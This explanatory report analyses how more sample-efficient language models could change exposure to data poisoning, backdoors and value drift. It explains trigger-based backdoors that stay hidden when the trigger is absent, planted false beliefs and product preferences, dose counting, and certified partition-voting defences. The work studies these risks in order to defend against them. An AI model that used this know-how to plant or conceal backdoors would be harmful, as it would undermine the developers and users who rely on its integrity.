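# How more sample-efficient learners would change poisoning and value-drift risks

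## What sample efficiency, data poisoning and value drift are

Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A person who can play a card game after watching one hand is more sample-efficient than one who has to watch ten. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are poor learners by this measure because they train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Developers would like to make them more sample-efficient, because a system that could learn a job from a few days of practice would be worth more than one that needs millions of worked examples.

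A system that can learn a useful lesson from one document might learn just as much from one false or harmful document. Attackers could plant such documents, which is called data poisoning. Even without an attacker, ordinary tasks and conversations could shift what the system favours or refuses, which is called value drift. But a system that learns fast from bad examples presumably learns fast from good ones too, so its developer may need fewer of them to repair the damage. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and much depends on when in its lifetime the system encounters the example.

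### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A single document contributes to only a few of these adjustments, out of a great many.

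Strangers write most of this text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the sources for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from Anthropic's own crawler, licensed and private datasets, text generated by other AI models, and chats from users who allowed it. The text alone runs to more than 10 trillion tokens, far too much for people to read before training. Anthropic has pointed out that such collections include personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that a future model trains on. Pretraining changes the weights, and its effects last as long as the model does unless later training weakens them.

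Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to much less text. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, written by contractors, the developer's staff or other models. Training raises the probability of that response given that instruction, and this change is also stored in the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, describes pretraining data as plentiful and low in quality, and fine-tuning data as scarce and high in quality.

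In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and a scoring process grades them. Training then makes a lasting change to the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For some tasks a program can do the grading, for instance by running the model's code. For others, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between two answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions paid crowd workers who make such choices. Because these workers supply judgements rather than text, an attacker would have to infiltrate the group of raters and could not poison the data just by publishing a web page.

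After release, a model's weights usually stop changing, but the model still adapts to examples in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Given three invoices in a company's format, it will normally produce the fourth in the same format. The adaptation ends when that input is gone. Parts of the input come from the company that built the application, the user and, if the system searches the web, whoever wrote the pages it finds. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of deployed models to instructions and data arriving in the same stream of text, which means a retrieved page can contain commands that the model may follow.

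Stored memory removes the time limit, because some assistants write notes to a file or database and load them in later sessions. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy once, every later recipe leaves out nuts. Anyone who can influence the input can influence the notes, which last until somebody deletes or rewrites them, even though no weights have changed. Such memory is one form of continual learning, which means learning through updates that persist while the system is in use. Other forms change the weights or the system's tools.

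### Poisoning, backdoors and drift

Data poisoning means placing examples in a system's training data or memory in order to change its behaviour. For example, a printer maker might post hundreds of invented reviews so that shopping assistants favour its printers. Reviews that no attacker has planted or altered are clean data. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks during training, and call a planted page that a finished model reads "indirect prompt injection". The wider definition fits better now that systems have memory, because a page that a system reads today can become a note that steers it next month. The narrower definition made sense when models forgot everything between sessions.

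A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, the trigger might be a coupon code. The shopping assistant compares printers fairly unless a message contains the code, in which case it recommends one brand. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 100 messages contain the code and 90 of the replies recommend the brand, the rate is 90%. In tests on classifiers, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) leaves out examples that already belong to the class the attacker wants, because they would count as successes even without an attack.

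A good backdoor also has no effect when the trigger is absent. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Without the trigger, the models' output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. A developer who runs the usual tests without knowing the trigger has little reason to suspect a backdoor.

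Values are harder to pin down. In a language model they are stable dispositions about what to pursue, favour or refuse, as shown in behaviour across many situations. A shopping assistant that puts the buyer's budget ahead of the seller's profit, for groceries and flights and printers alike, has a value in this sense, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn the idea into a measurement. They put many questions on one topic to a model, have a second model estimate how likely each reply is to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and take the average:

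$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ the topic, $x$ a question, $y$ the reply and $s$ the stance. Only questions that call for a judgement count, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", so a question about the current immigration rate is excluded.

Value drift is a change in a system's values through later learning, whether or not anyone intends it. If users of the shopping assistant keep rewarding compliments, and after some months it praises every purchase, its values have drifted. By the measure above, the size of a drift is the later average minus the earlier one. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model of three billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first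 9% of training. They think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model whose replies fill WildChat. If so, the data passed on a stance on immigration even though people had collected it for other reasons.

Lopsided data can have a similar effect, even without an attack. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three models on these sets using five different methods. When the models answered directly, their answers to the questions covered in training favoured the larger group more strongly than the training data did. Letting the models reason first mostly removed this exaggeration, but they still favoured the larger group. Survey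 opinions are only a small part of a system's values, and these models were not especially sample-efficient learners.

The two risks call for different defences. An attacker chooses examples for their effect but usually controls only a small fraction of the data, and has to keep those examples from looking odd. Ordinary experience is not selected to do harm, but it makes up nearly everything the system learns from. A filter for suspicious documents might catch the invented printer reviews, but it would miss six months of sincere thumbs-up for flattery because no single rating is suspicious.

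### Facts, habits and dispositions

A training example may change a fact that the model states, create a conditional habit (a behaviour tied to some feature of the input), or shift a broad disposition. Evidence about one of these changes is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments include clear examples of planted facts and habits. In what they call belief manipulation, they planted conversations with false answers, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. There is no trigger, so anyone who asks about the two rivers may get the wrong answer. The gibberish backdoor is a habit that most users would never trigger. They also planted a preference for HP printers over Epson, which is harder to classify. It looks like a value and affects all users, but it covers only one comparison, so you could infer almost nothing from it about whether the model would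 deceive a customer.

A disposition reaches further beyond the examples that produced it than a false belief or a habit does, so it needs a broader test. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 queries for each planted comparison, used 40 in the poison and held out 10. The held-out queries show whether a false belief survives a change of wording. Testing for a habit requires paired inputs, with and without the trigger, while testing for a disposition requires subjects that the training never touched. Liu and colleagues partly did this with survey questions they had left out of training. The answers still moved towards the majority in the training data, but by less.

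The number of planted examples needed probably also differs between obscure facts and values. Clean data may contain nothing about an obscure fact or a made-up trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts a planted example, whereas thousands of clean examples bear on whether a model should be honest. If one document can change what a model learns about an obscure fact, that is therefore only weak evidence that one document could change a value. The difficulty of changing a model's values is equally weak evidence that its factual knowledge is safe from poisoning.

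### The percentage assumption

Until recently, most research on poisoning described the attacker's power as a share of the training data, a practice that goes back to the learning theory of the 1980s. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li built on a model by Leslie Valiant in which each example has a fixed probability $\beta$ of coming from an adversary who may supply anything. They asked how large $\beta$ can get before learning fails. They also used the adversary to represent faulty teachers and bad transmission lines, whose errors might take any form.

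In this setting a share is the natural unit. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites as well known that the rate of corruption essentially sets a floor under the learner's error rate. The reason is simple enough. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about just one kind of input, which makes up a share $d$ of the honest examples. The adversary supplies the same input with the opposite label, equally often. Honest copies arrive at rate $(1-\beta)d$ and false ones at rate $\beta$, so the two balance when

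$$d = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so any label the learner chooses for that input is wrong under one of the rules every time the input comes up. With 1% corruption, the minimum error is about 1%, and collecting more data at the same corruption rate does not lower it.

However, the result concerns error over all inputs. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that the classic work considered only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want mistakes on particular cases. A backdoor causes mistakes on particular cases and barely changes average performance, so a defender can learn very little from a lower bound on average error about how many poisoned examples a backdoor takes.

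Researchers continued to measure poisoning attacks as a share of the dataset. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a threshold percentage that one family of attacks must cross to work, and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) limits the attacker to a fraction of the dataset. For language models, Zhang and colleagues mostly poisoned 0.1% of the dataset, or a billion tokens in every trillion. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is one exception, as it allows the adversary a bounded number of samples.

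On that assumption, larger datasets are harder to poison. If an attack needs a share $p$ of a dataset of $N$ tokens, the attacker must plant $pN$ tokens, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of tokens to plant. Larger models also get more data, by a common rule of thumb about 20 tokens per weight. If the attack needs 0.1% of the data and each planted document has 1,680 tokens, the average in later experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million weights. A model with 13 billion weights would require about 155,000, and a dataset of 10 trillion tokens about 6 million. Few attackers could write that much and get it all into the training set.

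Even on these terms, large datasets were not completely safe. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could feasibly poison 0.1% of the data, citing an estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia could be altered just before the site's periodic snapshots. Souly and colleagues calculated that this would amount to roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. But this attack requires a source that developers copy in full, and the general view was that risk fell as models grew.

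A larger dataset dilutes the poison, but that doesn't necessarily mean an attacker needs more poison. Larger models are also more sample-efficient, as Souly and colleagues point out, which works against the dilution. A learner that needs $k$ examples to pick up a lesson might need about $k$ regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset. If so, the quantity to watch is the dose, the number of poisoned examples that suffices for a stated effect on a stated system. Experiments since 2025 have found that counts matter more than percentages.

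Judging and protecting a sample-efficient system therefore starts with measuring what it learns from one example. The next step is to work out in theory whether learning from fewer examples makes a model easier or harder to poison, given that each clean example also counts for more. Experiments can then measure how much poisoned data it takes to instil triggered behaviours and, after that, to change values. Once the system is in use, the main questions are what persists from a single conversation and how values shift over months of continued learning. Those answers are needed to determine how good the defences must be, from checking data before the model learns from it to limiting, testing and reversing what it has learned.

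## Measuring what a model learns from one example

Current language models need far more examples than people do, although the size of the gap depends on what you count. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads some 200 million words by adulthood, at about 2,000 words an hour. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 to around a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if the 16 years before that count as training, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

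### How much of the gap is real

Patel argues that evolution could not have given people a pretrained network, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have found good learning rules and good goals for learning. That would explain why people learn from so little data, but models would still need more data than people do.

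A count of words leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this input brings a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which shrinks the gap to roughly a thousandfold. But blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are no less intelligent. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Sensory data therefore probably explains less of the gap than its volume suggests.

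A better objection is that the person in these comparisons already has experience, while the network starts with none. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on experience. They altered a simple platform game to hide which shapes were objects such as ladders and keys. Players then needed more than twenty minutes instead of under two, because they could no longer use what they knew. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) estimates that people are 100 to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than networks trained from scratch on the video game Dota 2, but it predicts a smaller gap for pretrained models.

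A pretrained model can pick up a new notation from a single example in its input. But Patel points out that developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce training material for each professional skill, and that in reinforcement learning a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times. Pretrained models seem to learn things close to what they already know quickly and new skills slowly. This is a problem for defenders because many of the lessons an attacker might plant are simple. For example, a model that has read about thousands of products needs to learn very little to prefer one printer.

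### What larger models could gain

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Could size alone close the gap? The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights, so on a crude comparison there is room to grow twentyfold. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the standard formula in 2022, in what researchers call the Chinchilla paper:

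$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are about 0.34 and 0.28.

Start from a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developer has split a fixed computing budget between weights and data so as to get the lowest loss. Training cost is proportional to $N \times D$, so a 1% increase in $N$ costs the same as a 1% increase in $D$. At the best split the two must also reduce the loss equally, which requires

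$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The weights term is therefore $b/a$ times the data term, and the two together come to $(1 + b/a)\,B/D^{b}$. Now let $N$ grow without limit. The weights term vanishes, and the data term alone can be as large as that sum without raising the loss. If $D'$ is the amount of data now needed,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} \approx 8.5$$

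An infinitely large model would thus need about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. By the same formula, a model with ten times the weights would need 3.7 times less, and one twenty times larger, the size of a brain, about 4.5 times less. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve in 2024, and their exponents lower the 8.5 to about 7. The savings may be smaller still in reinforcement learning. On StarPilot, a simple shooting game, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* estimates that an infinitely wide network would need about half as many interactions as the largest one tested.

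Even if the human advantage is only 50,000-fold, dividing it by 8.5 leaves a gap of almost 6,000-fold. The formula describes average loss under today's training methods, so larger models could still do some narrower things unusually quickly, such as memorising odd facts. But a learner with anything like human efficiency would need a different learning method. Its developer would have to measure its exposure to poisoning afresh, because they could not safely extrapolate from older models.

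### Whether efficiency is improving

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models, which have only been pretrained, predict unseen text. Its chief scientist proposed the measure as a shared yardstick for AI developers (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

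The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Anthropic then released its own curve, which also falls.

Lower loss alone doesn't show a leap in sample efficiency, because in the formula above, loss falls whenever a developer adds weights or data, even if the method of learning stays the same. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed growth then arrived together with two years of ordinary research. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on a larger share of code would probably do better on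 it without learning any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison.

To show that a new method is more sample-efficient, a developer would have to plot loss against the number of training tokens, with model size and data mix held fixed. If the method reached the old loss with half the tokens, it would be twice as efficient. Raschka asks for a plot of loss against computing power, which would help, but a developer can use more computing power to train on more data or to do more work per document, and only the second increases how much the model learns from each document.

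Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's curve leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post that contains the curve. This can hide large differences in capability. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities.

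Experiments that fix the amount of data give more direct evidence, and they show progress. Repeating a dataset for up to four passes works almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to ones in the dataset, then added its output to the training text. On average, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained models on 160 million tokens of computer-generated grid patterns, and the models then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

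These gains are real but tiny compared with a factor of 50,000. Two of the three methods also work by increasing the model's exposure to each document, either by repeating it or by adding new text based on it. A developer who adopted them would also increase the model's exposure to any poisoned document in the collection.

### One example can mean thousands of exposures

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on a single problem about how many photons it takes to break the bonds in a fragment of DNA. They report that its average score across mathematics, the sciences and other subjects rose from 6.4 to 30.8. Training instead on 1,389 selected mathematics problems raised the score to 25.0, and training on a standard set of about 8,000 raised it to 19.5.

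However, each training batch held 128 copies of the one problem, and training ran for 140 steps, so the model was given the problem 17,920 times. It wrote 16 answers each time, or nearly 287,000 in all. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for their group of 16. The model was therefore learning from a large and varied collection of its own attempts at the same problem.

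Much of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. When Li and colleagues put a single algebra problem in the input, without training the model, the average score rose to 19.4. One algebra problem could hardly teach biology, where the score went from 5.1 to 38.7, so the problem presumably prompted the model to use what it had learned in pretraining. The DNA problem raised the average only to 7.7 when used this way.

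The experiment still matters for poisoning because it shows that a single item can change behaviour across many subjects if the developer trains on it enough times. But an attacker who slips one item into a large dataset does not control how often the developer repeats it. Anyone who reports a dose should therefore give the number of distinct examples and the number of exposures separately.

### How to measure the effect of an example

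The basic method is to train the same model with and without the example and compare the results. For example, to measure the effect of a fake review claiming that one brand of printer never jams, researchers would start two training runs from the same saved copy of the model. One run would include the review, and the other would replace it with a harmless text of the same length, so that both models get the same amount of training. The researchers would then ask both models to recommend a printer.

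Next, vary the number of copies, say 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, with zero as the comparison. For a count $k$ and a set of test prompts $q$, the effect is

$$\Delta_q(k) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[m_q(\theta_{k,s}) - m_q(\theta_{0,s})\right]$$

where $m_q$ is the measured behaviour, such as the share of replies that recommend the brand, and $\theta_{k,s}$ is the model after training with $k$ copies. The index $s$ runs over $S$ random seeds, which are numbers that fix chance details of training such as the order of the data. Repeats are necessary because two runs on identical data can give different answers. If the difference within each pair of runs typically varies by 4 percentage points, the average over 16 pairs is uncertain by about 1 point, which is good enough to detect an effect of 5 points but not one of half a point.

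The test prompts should vary in how closely they relate to the text. Some should ask about the printer directly, some should ask about it in new words, and some should ask about the brand's cameras. Others should cover subjects unrelated to the brand, such as medical questions that test whether the model gives honest advice. If only the answers about the printer change, the model has learned a planted fact, but if it starts favouring sponsors on every subject, its disposition has changed.

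The last step is to plot the effect against the count, with a separate line for each distance. The dose is the count at which the line crosses a level chosen in advance. The plot is needed because curves with different shapes can have the same average. If the effect grows in proportion to the count, removing any copy reduces it. If there is no effect until the twentieth copy and the full effect by the fortieth, a filter that cuts 80 copies to 40 achieves almost nothing, while one that cuts them to 20 may solve the problem.

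The same test works for useful lessons. A developer can count how many honest reviews it takes to undo 30 false ones, and check whether that number falls as models become more efficient. If it falls by the same factor as the number of false reviews needed to mislead a model, the new model is easier to mislead and easier to correct by the same amount.

Testing one text at five counts plus the comparison, with 16 seeds each, takes 96 runs. Repeating a large model's pretraining that many times is impractical, so researchers usually insert the text into a short stretch of further training. This can overstate the effect because the model has little time to forget the text before the test, so it is worth running some trials with plenty of clean data after the text.

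### How few exposures change an answer

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) applied much of this procedure to 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician", and the texts ranged from true statements to scrambled words. One claims that people gather in the cold centres of hurricanes and associate joy with the colour vermilion.

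They trained models from three families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, in batches of eight examples. The new text took one of the eight places for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then compared the keyword's probability before and after, first following the text's own words and then following other openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". They called the second effect priming:

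$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid X)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ ranges over the openings. After learning the hurricane text, a model gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin, none of which the text mentions. The effect was much weaker, though not zero, for openings about other themes, such as jobs or countries. Three appearances of the text, spaced one every 20 batches, were enough to produce measurable priming.

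Sun and colleagues could predict the size of the effect before training. Of the eight measurements they took, the best predictor was the probability the model already assigned to the keyword in its context. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that. The pattern held in all three model families. A developer can run this check before training with a single pass over the text, but it would miss a poisoned text that the model already predicts well.

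These counts probably overstate what one web page could do in pretraining, because the example made up an eighth of every batch, while a pretraining batch may hold thousands of documents. The setup is closer to fine-tuning on a small dataset, or to a system that updates its weights after each day's work. The counts also compare the model before and after training, rather than models trained with and without the example, so the seven other examples in each batch could account for some of the change. A ratio can also mislead by itself, since a keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but will almost never appear in an answer.

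All 1,320 texts planted words and associations. The dose for a backdoor or a value needs its own experiments.

### Influence functions as a cheaper estimate

With millions of documents, a developer cannot retrain once for each. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. For a model trained on $n$ examples, adding one more copy of example $z$ changes a behaviour $m$ by approximately

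$$\Delta m \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights. Read it from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in weight space in which the loss on the example rises fastest, so the minus sign makes training move the other way. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the push where the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place and enlarges it where the data leaves them loose. The last factor, $\nabla m(\hat\theta)$, converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour. This gives a mathematical reason to expect obscure facts to be easy to plant.

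The estimate is very accurate for simple models. If the model is the average of 1,000 numbers, the formula predicts the effect of removing one of them to within 0.1%. The estimate is less reliable for large networks. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers must use rough approximations of it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the estimates for neural networks often match the effect of retraining poorly, and are closer to the effect of a small further adjustment to the finished model.

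A worse problem for measuring doses is that the formula is a linear approximation. It gives 100 copies of an example exactly 100 times the effect of one, so it would miss a behaviour that appears suddenly at the fortieth copy. It also leaves out when the model saw each example, and it fits reinforcement learning badly because the training examples there are the model's own answers, which change as its weights do.

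Influence functions are more useful for choosing which documents to test by retraining without them. If a model gives a suspicious answer, its developer can rank the training documents by their estimated influence on that answer, remove the top few hundred, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. If the answer persists, either the ranking missed the documents that caused it or enough copies of them remained to produce it.

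## Whether learning from fewer examples makes a model easier to poison in theory

A learner that needs fewer examples could be harder or easier to poison, and proofs support both possibilities. If a system can learn which printers are reliable from 100 honest reviews, a developer with a million reviews has far more than it needs and can use the surplus to outweigh false ones. But an attacker needs to plant only one review if that is enough to teach the system that a certain coupon code means "recommend HP". The two arguments differ in their assumptions about what the clean data contain and how the developer trains on them.

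### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The main argument that efficiency protects comes from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, in which Wang, Levine and Feizi propose a limit on what any defence can achieve. Suppose the most sample-efficient learner for a task needs $n$ clean examples to answer some input correctly. Given a training set of $N$ examples that an attacker may have altered, the conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most about

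$$\frac{N}{n}$$

up to a constant factor. Take a million examples. If the task needs 10,000 clean ones, the tolerance is on the order of 100. If it needs only 100, the tolerance is on the order of 10,000. Strictly speaking, $n$ belongs to the best possible learner, so inventing a better one doesn't move the limit. It lets the developer get closer to it.

The ratio comes from the chance that $n$ examples drawn at random from the poisoned set include any poison. If the poisoned share is far below $1/n$, most draws contain none, and a learner trained on one of these clean draws will usually be right. At a share of $1/n$, draws contain one poisoned example on average, and only about 37% are clean. At ten times that share, almost no draws are clean.

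The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. The limit applies to each input separately, because some inputs are harder than others. A handwritten 1 is easier to recognise than an 8, so it should take more poison to make a system misread the 1. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, because a system that always recommends HP can't be poisoned but is useless.

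Wang and colleagues proved the relation for a few simple tasks. In the easiest, photographs of $k$ bird species are already sorted perfectly into $k$ piles, and the learner only has to match names to piles. That takes on the order of $k$ examples, and an attacker who alters about $1/k$ of the training examples can defeat any learner by swapping two names. The hardest is pure memorisation, like learning a phone book with $m$ entries. The learner can't work out one number from the others, so it needs on the order of $m$ examples to be likely to see the entry it is tested on. In a training set of $N$ examples, each entry appears about $N/m$ times, and the attacker has to overwrite about that many copies.

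They also consider classes whose examples form round clouds of points, but for these they prove only a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. This matters because $N/n$ looks too pessimistic when honest examples disagree. Suppose 51% of a million reviewers prefer printer A. A learner can identify the majority view from a sample of 2,500 reviews about 84% of the time, so $N/n$ is 400, but an attacker would have to switch about 10,000 reviews to overturn the majority. With a 50.1% majority, $N/n$ falls to 4, but the attacker would still have to switch about 1,000 reviews. A good defence can therefore tolerate more poisoning on closely balanced questions than the conjecture allows.

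### Later results on targeted poisoning

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the relation that holds on average over inputs. The attacker sees the test input and then replaces a share $\eta$ of the training examples. The paper measures the task's difficulty by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which the candidate rules can assign every combination of yes and no answers. If one candidate rule is perfectly correct, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to $d\eta$.

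This agrees with the conjecture. Without an attacker, getting the error down to $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Setting $\varepsilon = d\eta$ and solving for the share gives

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{d} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

so the tolerable share is again one over the number of clean examples needed. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can concentrate. If the data cover ten unrelated questions equally and the attacker cares about one, poisoning 1% of the whole set amounts to poisoning 10% of the examples on that question.

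Attackers can do more damage when the data are noisy. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that when no candidate rule is perfect, the attacker can add an error of about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ to the best rule's own error. If $d\eta$ is 1%, the extra error is around 10%. The learner can keep the damage this low only if it uses some randomness. For example, a learner might see 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and have to guess one more, whose result the attacker already knows. One side usually leads by fewer than 100 tosses, so by altering one or two hundred the attacker can nearly always reverse the majority and make a learner that follows it guess wrong. A learner that guesses heads with a probability that rises gradually with the number of heads is much harder to manipulate, because a small change in the count only occasionally changes its guess.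 Chornomaz and colleagues found that this protection holds even if the attacker can see the learner's random numbers in advance.

These results concern an attacker with a particular target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to damage the model's answers on all inputs. Poisoned examples that spoil one answer may not affect another, so an indiscriminate attack can require much more poison than the limit for a single input suggests.

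### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A simple defence, Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, comes within a constant factor of the $N/n$ limit. It works as follows.

1. The developer assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups by a fixed calculation on its content, so that adding a document cannot move any other document.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
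3. To answer a question, all $k$ models vote, and the system returns the most common answer.

Each poisoned example lands in one group and can corrupt only one model. The proof assumes the worst, namely that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, then $r$ poisoned examples cannot change the answer as long as

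$$V_1 - V_2 > 2r$$

When 100 models vote 80 to 20, adding 29 poisoned examples can at worst narrow the result to 51 to 49, and a thirtieth could force a tie. When 1,000 models vote 800 to 200, the majority survives up to 299 poisoned examples. The defence is called certified because this guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. Editing an existing document counts as two changes, because the edited version may be assigned to a different group.

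Sample efficiency determines how many models the developer can train on separate parts of the data. If a model needs $n$ examples to perform well, a set of $N$ examples supports $N/n$ models. A learner that needs a tenth as many examples therefore allows ten times as many voting models, which together tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples if the votes split in the same proportions.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Training the individual models on altered copies of each image let them reach their old accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. When the researchers increased the number of groups to match, the number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

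The new models also made 600 or 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200. A single model would have trained on any poisoned image three to five times as often. The extra passes did not affect the vote's guarantee, because it already assumes that one poisoned image gives an attacker full control of a model.

That worst-case assumption is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' inner workings to calculate how robust their vote is to an attacker who can change only labels. For free-form documents, it is still safest to assume the worst case.

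### What a vote would cost for a language model

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so all the models have to vote on each token before any of them can continue. An attacker who changes an early token also changes everything that follows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) worked out guarantees of robustness to poisoning for this setting and tested them on small models.

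In their largest test, the system had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights, on each group. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. A vote among 500 models can guarantee at most about 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But with one processor running the models in turn, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 at once would restore the speed but require about 500 times the hardware.

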